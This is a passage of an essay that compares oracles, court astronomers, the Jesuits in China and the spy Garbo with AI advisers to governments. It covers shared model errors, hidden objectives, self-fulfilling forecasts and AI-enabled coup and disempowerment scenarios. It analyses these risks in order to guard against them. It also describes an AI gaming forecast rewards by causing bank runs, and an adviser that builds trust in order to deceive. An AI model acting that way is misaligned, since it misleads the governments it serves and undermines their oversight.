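That chance is high enough to justify keeping the model away from important decisions, although the test is still more likely to be wrong than right. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. These error rates are invented. Real ones would be hard to measure because researchers can most easily try such a test on models in which they planted the aim themselves, and a test that finds planted aims might miss one that arose by accident.

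The minister also can't rely on public debate to test an interpretation, as the Athenians did. Every citizen could understand the verses about Salamis, so Themistocles could challenge the experts in front of people able to judge his argument. Very few people can judge a claim about a model's internals, and for many leading models only the developer has the full access needed to check one. Its specialists are then almost the only people who can interpret the model, and they work for a company that would like a reassuring answer. If the developer let independent specialists run the same tests, the minister still couldn't judge their methods, but he would at least find out whether the specialists disagreed.

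## Can AI advice be proved wrong where oracles could not?

A minister who can't follow the specialists' methods can still check whether an adviser's predictions come true. In a famous Greek story, a king chose which oracle to trust in roughly this way, and the choice ruined him.

### Croesus tests the oracles

Croesus, who ruled Lydia in what is now western Turkey in the sixth century BC, was considering an attack on the growing Persian empire. According to Herodotus, he first tested several oracles to find out which he could trust. He sent envoys to ask each one, on an agreed day, what he was doing at that moment. So that nobody could guess the answer, he cut up a tortoise and a lamb that day and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid. The Pythia at Delphi convinced him by replying that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze below and bronze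 above.

Croesus sent Delphi a fortune in gold and asked whether he should make war on the Persians. The oracle answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, fought an indecisive battle and went home for the winter. The Persian king, Cyrus, followed him and captured him and his capital. Croesus then sent to Delphi to ask why Apollo had misled him. The Pythia replied that he should have asked which empire Apollo meant, and Croesus accepted that the mistake was his.

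Historians have good reasons to doubt this. Croesus fell in about 546 BC, some 60 years before Herodotus was born, so none of these answers is Historical by Fontenrose's rule. Delphi still displayed the king's gold, and its priests needed to explain why Apollo had let such a generous client lose his kingdom. The reply that Croesus should have asked another question looks like such an explanation. Xenophon gives a different one, in which Croesus says he offended Apollo by testing him.

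Even if the story is invented, it describes a mistake that a careful person could make. An oracle was unlikely to pass the test by luck, but a right answer still had two possible explanations. Either the Pythia could perceive distant events, or somebody who knew the plan had told the priests. Suppose that before the test Croesus had thought there was a 2% chance of a leak and a 0.1% chance that the Pythia had such a gift. Either would produce the right answer, so after the test a leak would still be 20 times as likely as the gift, and an oracle that relied on an informant might know nothing about Persia.

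Tests of AI on past events can suffer from leaks too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. On 154 of them, all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Spiro treated those answers as probable leaks and repeated the main analysis without them.

The answer about the war had a different fault. It would come true whether Croesus or Cyrus won, so Croesus could not learn from it which of them would win. It could have failed only if both empires had survived, as they had in Lydia's previous war with the Medes. When Croesus complained, Delphi blamed his reading of it. An oracle whose failures can always be explained away has unfalsifiable authority, meaning that no failed answer can reduce its standing.

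### Why precise predictions survived too

Vague answers and good excuses can't fully explain why people went on trusting divination. Hong points out that vague statements impress clients less than precise ones. One Chinese client marvelled that a diviner knew he had broken his elbow at age five. Among the Nuosu of south-west China, people complained to Hong about diviners whose statements could apply to anyone, such as that the client had headaches.

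The Azande could blame a wrong verdict on old poison, a broken taboo, angry ghosts or sorcery. Hong cites the psychologist Samuel Gershman, who argues that such excuses can be reasonable. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune. But on Gershman's account, every failure should still reduce confidence in the main theory a little.

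Suppose a man is 99% sure that the poison oracle works. He thinks that a working oracle gives a wrong answer one time in ten, because of bad poison, and that a useless one is wrong half the time. After one wrong answer he should still be about 95% sure, so he is right to suspect the poison first. But if the oracle is useless, about five of its first ten answers will be wrong, and his confidence should fall to about 37%. After ten wrong answers in 20, it should be below 1%. Someone who kept an honest count would therefore give up the oracle fairly soon, even if he blamed some wrong answers on bad poison.

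People mostly didn't keep an honest count of right and wrong predictions. The best evidence comes from predictions of an unborn child's sex, which leave no room for interpretation. A Chinese mathematics textbook from about the third to fifth century gives a typical method. It starts with 49, adds the months of pregnancy, subtracts the mother's age, and then subtracts 1, 2, 3 and so on for as long as possible. An odd remainder means a boy. For a woman of 29 who is nine months pregnant, the remainder is 1, so the method predicts a son, and the birth would show within weeks whether that was right.

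In *The psychology and social dynamics of fetal sex prognostication in China*, Hong and Zinin searched ancient oracle-bone inscriptions, official histories, encyclopedias and local gazetteers for predictions of a fetus's sex, and found 114. More than half relied on dreams. Modern tests have found no folk method that does much better than chance, about 50%. Yet more than 90% of the predictions in the histories, encyclopedias and gazetteers were right.

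If the true success rate was 50%, writers could have produced a reported rate of 90% by omitting about 89% of the failures or by rewriting 80% of them as successes. However, many of these stories were probably never records of real predictions. In one, a diviner correctly predicts that a governor's wife will have a son who will govern the same place and die on a particular terrace there. Somebody who knew how the son died very likely made up the prophecy. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence of what Chinese readers were told than of how many real failures went unrecorded.

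Ordinary conversation seems to have a similar bias. When Hong asked Nuosu villagers to recall predictions of a baby's sex, about 90% of those they remembered had been right. The villagers had no literary reason to improve the stories, so selective memory is a more likely explanation.

Hong explains that someone whose own experience suggests a method works 50% of the time, and who hears stories in which it works 90% of the time, will tend to settle somewhere in between. For example, a woman who has seen ten predictions, five of them right, and has heard about 30 more, 27 of them right, might add them up and conclude that the method works 80% of the time. She should ask how likely she would have been to hear a story if the prediction had failed. If nobody tells stories about failures, she would eventually hear success stories even if the method were useless, so the 27 successes add almost nothing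 to what she has seen herself.

The same bias can sustain belief in the poison oracle. Suppose a second man gives the oracle a 50% chance of working. He hears about every success but only one failure in ten. If the oracle is useless, then out of 20 answers he will hear of ten successes and one failure. If he takes these reports at face value, he should become about 99% sure that the oracle works.

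In the 12th century, the Chinese scholar Lü Zuqian discussed a famous chronicle full of accurate divinations. He remarked that people must have made tens of thousands of divinations in the 222 years it covered, and that its author had recorded only the few dozen that succeeded. He was right, but Hong and Zinin found that few scholars made this objection. Many people also lacked a standard of comparison. Some Nuosu thought a diviner who correctly predicted the sex of half of all babies was fairly good at it, although guessing would do as well.

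AI forecasting contests solve much of this problem. The organizers record every forecast before the event, so nobody can leave out the failures later, and they compare the results with those of other forecasters. No oracle is known to have had a comparable record. But the contests don't remove every kind of selection. Hong and Zinin note that when people try many useless methods at once, some will look good by luck. Metaculus's summer contest in 2026 included 274 bots. If each had answered eight yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there would have been a 66% chance that at least one got all eight right. Real contests use far more questions, but an advertisement that mentions only a company's best month might rely on just a few.

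Most people who consult a chatbot have no such record of the answers it has given them. They rely on memory and other people's stories, much as the Nuosu did. Some of these stories may be about the chatbot's mistakes, since an absurd mistake makes a good story, but they are still a poor guide to how often it is right.

### Two ancient checks

Some people who consulted diviners tried to test the answer without waiting for the outcome. The Azande used their reversed test, which repeated the question with life and death swapped, to decide matters such as whether a man had committed adultery.

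This was a precaution against bad poison. If a batch were so strong that it killed 90% of fowls whatever the question, a single test would condemn 90% of the accused. With two tests, a guilty verdict requires a death followed by a survival, and an innocent verdict requires a survival followed by a death. Each happens 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and the other 82% of trials produce no verdict. Guilty and innocent verdicts are equally likely however strong or weak the poison is. The mathematician John von Neumann later suggested the same trick for getting fair results from a biased coin.

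Checking whether two answers agree works better with an informative source than with a fair coin, which gives no information about adultery. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent, two answers that agree are right about 84% of the time.

A chatbot's mistakes are usually not independent in this sense. If its training text contained a false report about the size of an army, the chatbot may repeat it however the ruler words his question, and so pass the reversed test.

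The Assyrian king Sennacherib, who came to power in 705 BC, reportedly tried to get independent answers from his diviners. His father, Sargon II, had died in battle and his body was never recovered, which suggested that he had angered a god. In a damaged text that scholars call the *Sin of Sargon*, Sennacherib asks his diviners whether Sargon had honoured the gods of Assyria too far above those of Babylonia. He splits them into groups that can't talk to each other and has them examine the entrails of sacrificed animals. The groups agree that this was Sargon's sin.

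Many scholars date the text to the reign of Sennacherib's son Esarhaddon, who was rebuilding Babylon and would have liked this answer, so the agreement may be an invention. But the method was sensible, because it kept the diviners from copying each other and made it harder for them to conspire.

It couldn't make them fully independent, because they had learned from the same handbooks and could all guess what the king wanted to hear. Three groups answering a yes-or-no question at random would all agree a quarter of the time, but if each gave the answer it thought the king wanted, they would agree nearly every time, even without exchanging a word.

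### When several models agree

A ruler who puts the same question to a chatbot in three separate windows is doing roughly what Sennacherib did. The three copies can't communicate with each other, but they have the same training, so they share any false belief or hidden objective (an aim that a system pursues without disclosing it) that the training produced. If they agree, he learns that the answer is stable, but he doesn't get independent confirmation that it is true.

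Using models from different companies should help, but less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Set of questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if models chose among wrong answers at random |
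|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues counted only wrong answers, because two good models will agree on many questions simply because both are right. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. A ruler who picks the three most accurate models may therefore be picking three that tend to make the same mistakes.

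Random choice is a low standard of comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and three human ministers might choose the same one. The measurements show that models are far from independent, but not that they are less independent than human ministers.

A newer study suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap must come from weaker models in the vote. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that helps little if the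 user doesn't know which one.

The evidence about forecasts is weaker. Spiro compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of them old models by now, and found an average correlation of 0.77. He concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise. But he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up. Imagine two forecasters who pick their probabilities at random, without looking at the question or at each other, for events that happen half the time. The correlation between their errors would be

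(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75,

where 1/4 is the variance of the outcomes and 1/12 is the variance of the random forecasts. The models may well share mistakes, but a figure of 0.77 can't establish it.

Spiro also reports that the models' errors resembled those human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed. On questions about technology, for example, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 percentage points. He compared only five topics, so the resemblance could be a coincidence (p = 0.053). If it is real, an AI that agrees with a ruler may sometimes be repeating a mistake from its training text that the ruler also makes.

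Shared mistakes can make agreement among AI models much less reliable. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they all recommend attack, the recommendation is right 98% of the time. But if they in effect copy one another on 70% of questions and answer the rest independently, a unanimous recommendation is right only 83% of the time, barely better than asking one model. A ruler who still assumes 98% has gained little accuracy by consulting three models and is far too confident in their advice.

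Asking several models is still worth the trouble for the disagreements it reveals, as long as the ruler treats agreement as weak evidence.

Shared mistakes also make it harder for one AI to check another. Kim and colleagues tested this by having one model grade the others' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. To find out how often a model is wrong, someone has to compare its answers with the facts.

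### From scored questions to a war

People can compare AI's answers with the facts for many questions, such as whether a bill will pass or what a drug does. This is an advantage over most oracles. But the answers to a ruler's most important questions are often the hardest to check.

A defeat does not refute an adviser that gave a 70% chance of victory, just as it did not refute Apollo. Suppose the ruler thinks that events this adviser gives a 70% chance are equally likely to have a true rate of 70% or 50%. One defeat should lower his confidence in the 70% rate from 50% to 37.5%. A hundred similar forecasts would almost certainly show which rate is right, but no ruler fights a hundred similar wars. He may therefore trust the adviser about the war because of how well it has forecast other things.

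Croesus trusted an oracle's answer about an empire because it had correctly answered a question about a stew. Some diviners among the Mambila of Cameroon and Nigeria, who practise divination with spiders, reason in a similar way. Hong notes that a diviner may test a spider by asking it "Am I here?" and discard it if it gets the answer wrong. About half of all spiders would pass by luck, and a spider that could tell who was in front of it would not necessarily know what had made a child ill. Similarly, in 17th-century China, accurate astronomical predictions helped decide who ran the office that also chose lucky days.

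Suppose an AI adviser has been right on 90% of scored yes-or-no questions. The ruler thinks there is an even chance that its skill extends to wars, and that otherwise it does no better than a coin. He should expect its answer about the war to be right

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%

of the time. Another thousand scored questions about elections and oil prices would tell him more exactly whether the 90% is really 89% or 91%. They would tell him almost nothing about whether the even chance is a good guess, which matters far more here. A long record can therefore make him more confident without giving him better grounds for going to war.

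An honest AI system can be worse at questions unlike those on which people have tested it. It needs no bad intentions to mislead them, unlike the enemy in Sobel's model, who earns credibility in order to exploit it. But skill may also carry over well. Someone who forecasts elections, oil prices and epidemics accurately probably has some general ability to weigh evidence, and it would be strange if that didn't help at all with forecasting wars.

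The ruler can find out more by choosing test questions that resemble his decision. He could check whether the adviser's accuracy falls as events become rarer or more distant. He could also divide the large question into smaller ones whose answers he will soon know. After the indecisive battle, Croesus sent his allies home because he didn't expect Cyrus to march on the Lydian capital that winter. "Will Cyrus attack before spring?" has a clear answer and a deadline. If an adviser had confidently said no, Croesus would have learned within weeks that it had misjudged Cyrus, but by then it would have been too late. A ruler would do better to ask such questions before the war, about smaller moves by the same opponent.

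### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Even a perfect score can mislead if a forecast was self-fulfilling, meaning that it came true because people acted on it. Oracles could make such forecasts too. If the Spartans fought harder because Apollo had promised them victory, the promise may have helped them win.

Bank runs are the standard example. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can fail if too many depositors want their money back at once. Suppose 10% of depositors withdraw their money in a normal week, and the bank will fail if more than 30% do. A well-known AI publishes its estimate of the chance that the bank will fail, and for every two percentage points in that estimate, another 1% of depositors withdraw.

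| Published chance of failure | Depositors who withdraw | What happens | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | The bank survives | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | The bank survives | 0.04 |
| 100% | 60% | The bank fails | 0 |

A forecast that the bank faces no risk and a forecast that it is certain to fail both get a perfect score, because the bank survives after the first and the second causes it to fail. Someone who later looked only at the scores couldn't tell which forecast had caused the failure.

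The incentives get worse if the future is uncertain. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the bank will fail this week because of bad loans, whatever its depositors do. If the AI publishes an honest 20%, it causes no run, and its average Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If it announces certain failure instead, it causes the run and scores a perfect 0. Rewarding the AI for accuracy would therefore encourage it to cause bank failures. It would have to learn to do this from cases in which its forecasts affected events. Most forecasting contests provide few such cases, because hardly anyone acts on the entries, but advising governments could provide many more.

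Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions have influenced. If the predictions change people's behaviour only slightly, and some technical conditions hold, the process settles at a stable point, where the model fits the world its predictions produce. But a stable point isn't necessarily the best outcome. In the bank example, the forecasts of 0% and 100% are both stable, because each is the best possible forecast for the week it brings about.

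Later work has applied the idea to medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients once doctors start using it and still look accurate. For example, if a model predicts that some patients will do badly, doctors may decide not to give them a demanding treatment. The patients then do badly, as predicted, although the treatment might have helped them.

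A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in 40 days, but its people repent and God spares the city. Similarly, if a government privately receives a forecast that a bank will fail and lends it money in time, the bank survives and the forecast looks wrong. A ruler who judged advisers only by whether their predictions came true would dismiss the one whose warning saved the bank, and might promote the one who started the run.

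Similar problems could arise in foreign policy. An AI tells a ruler that his neighbour will probably attack within a year, so he moves troops to the border. The neighbour takes this as preparation for an invasion and attacks first. The AI's record improves, and the ruler will listen to it more closely next time.

An adviser's reputation affects how strongly its forecasts shape events. If depositors hardly believed the AI, so that withdrawals rose by only a tenth of its estimate, a forecast of certain failure would bring withdrawals to just 20%. The bank would survive, and the AI would be seen to be wrong. But if the AI had earned enough trust by forecasting other things, such as elections and the weather, the same forecast would come true. A good record can therefore bring about an event that would not otherwise have happened, and the successful forecast is then added to the record.

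One remedy is to keep some forecasts sealed until the events have happened. Nobody can act on a sealed forecast, so its score measures only what the adviser foresaw. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a similar rule for training AI systems that only answer questions: the system earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Neither method helps much with a unique decision, since a ruler can't both use the advice and leave it sealed. But if an adviser does well when people act on its forecasts and badly when they can't, the ruler should suspect that the adviser's influence explains part of its success.

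Most oracles had authority without good evidence that they deserved it. An AI adviser may have plenty of good evidence, but from questions unlike the ruler's or from events that its own forecasts helped to cause. This is harder to guard against, because a ruler who checks the adviser's record is already doing what a sceptic would recommend. He also has to ask what the record measured. If the story is true, Croesus had excellent evidence that Delphi knew what he was cooking, but this didn't show that it could advise him on going to war.

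## Which precedents understate the risk, and which fit better?

A precedent understates a risk when someone who had prepared only for the precedent would be unprepared for the real thing. Kinds of divination differ a good deal in this respect. Croesus may have ruined himself by trusting Delphi, but no ancient writer suggests that anyone there wanted him to lose. A ruler who learned from his story would be prepared for ambiguous advice and for the danger of reading too much into one good answer, but not for an adviser that knows he would lose the war and hopes he will start it anyway.

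| Kind of divination | What the source could know | Whose aims could shape the answer | How far it understates the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly thrown lots and the poison oracle | Nothing about the question | Nobody's | Most |
| Private questions at Dodona | Little beyond what the client said aloud | Perhaps the priests', though they had little to gain | A great deal |
| A political answer at Delphi that somebody had arranged | Whatever the person behind it knew | That person's | Less |
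| Omens read by officials at the Assyrian and Han courts | Court politics, and sometimes the dates of eclipses | The officials' | Least |

A fair lot's mistakes are random, so they can't be concentrated on the important questions as a hostile adviser's can. Uninformative signs can still do harm. Nicias lost an army in Sicily after heeding an eclipse that carried no information about the campaign there.

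Perialla's answer about Demaratus's father carried no information either. But Cleomenes knew exactly what effect it would have in Sparta, which was all he needed to know. A source can do harm when somebody using it understands the listener, even if nobody involved knows much about the subject.

Among diviners, court officials come closest to an informed adviser with its own aims. The Assyrian scholars who told the king when to expect an eclipse also told him what it meant, and they had careers to protect. But the king's other ministers knew as much about politics as the scholars did. We have to look beyond divination to find an adviser whose knowledge nobody else at court could match.

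### The Jesuits and the calendar

Chinese emperors had employed foreigners to predict eclipses since the Tang dynasty, first Indian Brahmans and later Arabs, as *The Eclipse of 21 June 1629 in Beijing* (2020) recounts. Jesuit missionaries noticed how prestigious this work was and began to compete for it. They persuaded Chongzhen, the last Ming emperor, that they were the best people to correct the calendar.

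The Jesuits weren't the most accurate on every measure. *Under the starry coat of astronomy* quotes figures for one eclipse from the astrophysicist Jean-Marc Bonnet-Bidaud. The Chinese bureau was one minute out on the time of the maximum, the Jesuits were ten minutes early, and the Muslim astronomers were out by more than an hour. But the Jesuits came closest on how much of the Sun the Moon would cover, predicting 16% when the true figure was 20%, while the Chinese bureau predicted 32%. The emperor's best choice of astronomers for this eclipse would have depended on whether he cared more about its timing or its size.

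After the Manchus took Beijing in 1644, the German Jesuit Johann Adam Schall von Bell predicted that September's solar eclipse more accurately than his Chinese and Muslim rivals. The new Qing rulers put him in charge of the Astronomical Bureau, which chose lucky times for state rituals and issued the official calendar that people used to plan their daily lives.

Schall wanted converts, and nobody at court could have missed this, since he was a priest who built churches. Jami (2015), in *Revisiting the Calendar Case (1664-1669)*, describes the Jesuits' astronomy in China as a means to an end. Li (2020), in *The Opposition of Confucians to Catholicism in the Early Qing Dynasty*, cites an estimate that the number of Chinese Catholics grew from 2,500 in 1610 to 150,000 by 1650. The Shunzhi emperor trusted Schall on astronomy and gave land for churches, but he did not defer to him on religion.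 He never converted, and he wrote that he had not read a single Christian book.

Schall's success also let him weaken his competitors. In 1657 he got the Bureau's Muslim section closed. Its head, Wu Mingxuan, had been wrong about when Mercury would appear, and the court condemned him to death before a general pardon freed him. Li adds that Schall tested student astronomers on the Western system. This left the emperor with fewer people to ask for a second opinion about the next eclipse. An accurate adviser can have the same effect unintentionally if a government dismisses its own experts because it no longer seems to need them.

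### Yang Guangxian's objection

Yang Guangxian, a scholar who held no office, began attacking the Jesuits in 1659. Some of his charges were absurd, such as his claim that the Bureau had killed an infant prince's mother and then the emperor by choosing an unlucky time to bury the prince. All three had died of smallpox. According to the historian Huang Yi-Long, whose work Jami reviews, the burial charge did more than any other to bring Schall down. Yang also accused Schall of using the calendar as cover for collecting state secrets and plotting a revolt with Westerners in Macao, the Portuguese settlement on the south coast. Li says that no evidence of a revolt turned up.

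Yang also made a better argument, that China would be better off without a good calendar than with Westerners. He pointed out that the Han dynasty had lasted 400 years even though its calendar often put solar eclipses on the wrong day.

His argument becomes clearer as a decision problem. Let *B* be the benefit of a more accurate calendar, *p* the chance that the missionaries would seriously harm the state, and *L* the loss if they did. The emperor should keep them only if

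*B* > *p* × *L*.

Yang's example of the Han was a reason to think *B* was small, and his charges about Macao were meant to show that *p* × *L* was large. An eclipse contest shows who predicts better, so it is evidence about *B* but not about *p*, because a conspirator can calculate an eclipse as well as an honest priest can. Yang could therefore have lost every contest and still been right. He also saw a way to keep some of the benefit without the risk. Jami reports that he was willing for China to have Western astronomy if this did not require letting Jesuits live and preach there.

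In 1664 the four regents who ruled for the young Kangxi emperor put Schall on trial. They eventually spared him, but they had five Christian astronomers beheaded and banished the missionaries from the provinces. They then made Yang head of the Bureau, although he protested, correctly, that he lacked the technical skill.

In *The letter of Gabriel de Magalhães 2 January 1669*, Cullen (2023) translates the Jesuit's account of Yang's difficulties. Yang had claimed that knowledge of the heavens depended on observing certain "exhalations" in spring. He built a room for this at the emperor's expense, but in three years no exhalations appeared. He explained that the method had been lost for 1,200 years and promised to look for somebody who knew it. Senior officials complained that he was treating them like children. Magalhães called Yang "the Adversary" and hoped to encourage his fellow Jesuits,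 so he is not a neutral witness, but Cullen finds that other sources don't contradict him where they can be compared.

By December 1668 Kangxi, who was 14, had to choose between an adviser who couldn't do the work and advisers who could but were loyal to someone else. He asked for proof he could see for himself. Ferdinand Verbiest, a Jesuit who had been Schall's assistant, suggested predicting the length of the shadow that an upright pole would cast at noon. He succeeded on three consecutive days, and the court demanded a pole of a different height for the second trial. Yang and Wu first said they could make such predictions too, then admitted they couldn't. This was a better test than the one Croesus supposedly set, because nobody could leak the length of a shadow that had not yet been cast. Another contest between Verbiest and Wu followed in early 1669, the subject of *Ferdinand Verbiest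 and the ‘Muslim astronomical system’ of Wu Mingxuan, 1669*, and Verbiest took over the calendar.

The historian Chu Pingyi argues that Verbiest really won when the emperor agreed to a test that Verbiest himself had proposed. Jami has reservations, pointing out that Kangxi had asked for visible proof and that the witnesses were courtiers who, as Kangxi later lamented, understood nothing of the subject. Her point partly supports Chu's. The shadow was a fair test of whether Verbiest could calculate the Sun's position, but a court that knows nothing about a subject has to rely on the candidates even to learn what a fair test would be. A government that judges AI models by benchmarks their developers chose is in much the same position.

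Verbiest's predictions were correct, but *Science, Politics and Religion* argues that he could succeed only because Kangxi was using the case to assert himself against the regents. Kangxi arrested the most powerful of them, Oboi, in June 1669. Even a correct answer may need the support of a powerful person who finds it convenient.

### Who got what they wanted?

Kangxi kept the astronomers but forbade them to spread their religion, and he put a Manchu official over the Bureau. He didn't apply the ban consistently, and in 1692 he formally tolerated Christianity. By about 1700 China had roughly 200,000 Catholics. Late in his reign he prohibited the religion after a long dispute over whether Chinese ceremonies for ancestors were idolatry. Jesuits nevertheless kept a leading position in the Bureau for about a century and a half from Schall's appointment and supplied the emperors with calendars,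 but no emperor became a Christian.

Li gives Yang too much credit in concluding that the real victory was his because the Qing dynasty kept to Chinese traditions. Yang died in disgrace on the journey home, and Li himself says that the dispute over ceremonies was the main cause of the later prohibition. But the case shows that a government can use an adviser's knowledge while frustrating his aims. Preaching was visible and separate from astronomy, so the court could ban one and keep the other. If the Jesuits had pursued their aim by falsifying the calendar, the court couldn't have separated that aim from their astronomy by decree.

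Kangxi also protected himself by learning the subject. He wrote that he had studied astronomy for more than 20 years to avoid being confused about it. This probably helped when Verbiest tried to extend his authority from shadows to astrological forecasts of weather and disease, and counted approximate agreement as success. Kangxi criticized the astrology, and Verbiest had to moderate his claims.

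The Jesuits are a poor precedent for AI because they were few and easy to ignore. In December 1668 only three remained in Beijing, under house arrest, and Magalhães was unsure who had told the emperor they were there. They served one court, which had to send for them. They also disagreed with each other. In 1649 Magalhães had written to Rome to denounce Schall for using astronomy to support superstitions such as the choice of lucky days. Copies of one AI model would share their training much more completely than these two priests did. People in Beijing also easily understood why a missionary would want converts, even though they disagreed about how dangerous the Jesuits were.

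### Columbus takes credit for the Moon

In 1503, Christopher Columbus ran his worm-eaten ships aground in Jamaica. The islanders fed his crew for months in exchange for small goods, then became reluctant to continue. Columbus had an almanac, perhaps by the German astronomer Regiomontanus, that predicted a total lunar eclipse for the evening of 29 February 1504. He told the local leaders that his God was angry with them about the food and would show his anger in the Moon.

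When the Moon went dark, the frightened islanders promised Columbus supplies if he would ask God to forgive them. He went to his cabin, waited until the eclipse was about to end, and came out to announce that God had agreed. The story comes from Columbus's own party, who may have embellished it, but the eclipse was real and its total phase lasted about 48 minutes.

Columbus wanted food, and he knew from an almanac when the Moon would darken and recover. He earned the islanders' trust with a single prediction, which he chose himself and which could hardly fail. They rightly inferred that he knew something they didn't, but they were wrong about what it was because they had no reason to think of an almanac.

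The end of the eclipse was more useful to him than the beginning, because anyone who knows that a danger will pass can promise to remove it and then take the credit. An AI adviser that foresaw that a currency crisis would end on Friday could recommend some measure on Wednesday, and the finance minister would see the crisis end soon after he followed the advice. Scoring the adviser's forecasts wouldn't expose the trick, since this one was correct. The minister would need to know what would have happened if he had done nothing.

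The case is a poor fit in other respects. Columbus needed only one deception, which had to last only until a rescue ship came, and his hungry crew's motives were easy to guess. Most governments would also be less helpless than the Jamaicans, who had no astronomer to consult. A government can ask experts to check an AI's claim about an eclipse or a currency.

### Garbo

The spy the British called Garbo behaved much more like the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth until a lie is worth the loss of his reputation. Garbo was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who hated the Nazis. When the British turned down his offers of help, he volunteered to spy for Germany. He pretended to report from Britain, but wrote his reports in Lisbon, using guidebooks and other published material. In 1942 the British took him on and moved him to London, where he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network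 of 27 agents, whose expenses the Germans paid.

Garbo's handlers knew a great deal about Allied plans, and they wanted Germany to lose. They earned the Germans' trust in him by mixing falsehoods with true reports that could do little harm. The cleverest true report was a letter about the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. It described a real convoy and carried a postmark from before the landings, but the British made sure it arrived after them. The Germans regretted the delay and praised the report.

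Garbo did something similar on the night of the Normandy landings in June 1944. The British let him radio a warning a few hours before the troops went ashore. The German operator in Madrid wasn't listening and didn't answer until the morning, so Garbo could add true details that no longer mattered and complain about the Germans' negligence.

Garbo told his important lie on 9 June, when he reported that the landings were a diversion and that a large army in south-east England was waiting to attack near Calais. Most of that army didn't exist. Germany kept 2 armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais through July and August, and awarded Garbo the Iron Cross. It is hard to say how many divisions stayed because of him, since other double agents, dummy equipment and false radio traffic supported the same story, and many German commanders already expected an attack near Calais.

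The Germans seem to have taken the late letter as evidence that Garbo was loyal, reasoning that an enemy would not have revealed such valuable information. But the information had been valuable only before the letter arrived, so an enemy would have lost almost nothing by sending it late.

Garbo's early career is more worrying than Sobel's model because it shows that an enemy doesn't need a perfect record if its listener can't check the answers and accepts excuses. His inventions from Lisbon contained mistakes that anyone who knew Britain might have caught, but the Germans kept him on. They also stuck with him when his network failed to warn them. When one imaginary agent in Liverpool should have seen the invasion fleet for North Africa, Garbo reported that the man had fallen ill and died, and the British placed an obituary in a local newspaper.

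Garbo still had disadvantages that an AI adviser wouldn't share. Many people had to decide which truths he could tell, and any of them might have revealed the deception. The British had to break German ciphers to find out whether Berlin believed him, while people who use a chatbot often tell it what they think of its answer. He had only one client, whom he reached by letter or by radio at set times. The Germans also knew that a British deception would be about the place of the invasion, so they had good reason to doubt his report on it, but they believed it anyway. People advised by a system whose aim nobody chose might not know which subject to be suspicious about.

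### One adviser and many leaders

Delphi is a better precedent than Garbo for an adviser's reach, because in Herodotus's account it discouraged both Athens and Argos from fighting the Persians. An AI model could advise far more governments than Delphi did, and have far more information about each.

Sharing an adviser makes mistakes happen together, even if it doesn't increase their average number. Suppose 100 governments face a financial crisis, and each has a 10% chance of getting bad advice. If their advisers err independently, about ten governments will be misled, and the chance that 30 or more will be misled is less than one in a million. If they all rely on one adviser that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 10% chance that it misleads all 100. That would leave no other governments to notice the mistake and help repair it, as they normally could.

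A single adviser for everyone is unlikely, because rival powers will probably prefer their own models. If four independent advisers each serve 25 governments, and each has a 10% chance of misleading them, the chance that all 100 are misled falls to one in 10,000. But the chance that at least 25 are misled together is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The four advisers would probably not be fully independent, since models from different companies share many mistakes.

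*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, draws a larger conclusion from scale. It argues that people could lose their influence over society without any hostile AI or any single great advance in what AI can do. Its argument is roughly that governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. When AI does the work more cheaply, each replacement makes sense by itself. But institutions that need people less also have less reason to respond to them, and people may eventually have too little power to reverse the change.

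The deceivers are bad precedents for this risk, because it doesn't require deception. The Astronomical Bureau is a slightly better precedent. After about 20 years under a Jesuit, its new leaders couldn't predict the length of a shadow. But the regents had chosen Yang to lead it even though he had never been a professional astronomer, so his failure may owe more to their choice than to dependence on foreigners.

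Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, worry instead about people who would use AI to seize power. They consider future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Their summary of the report points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or expose a plot. A head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company who could replace them with obedient AI would no longer face that check, even in an established democracy.

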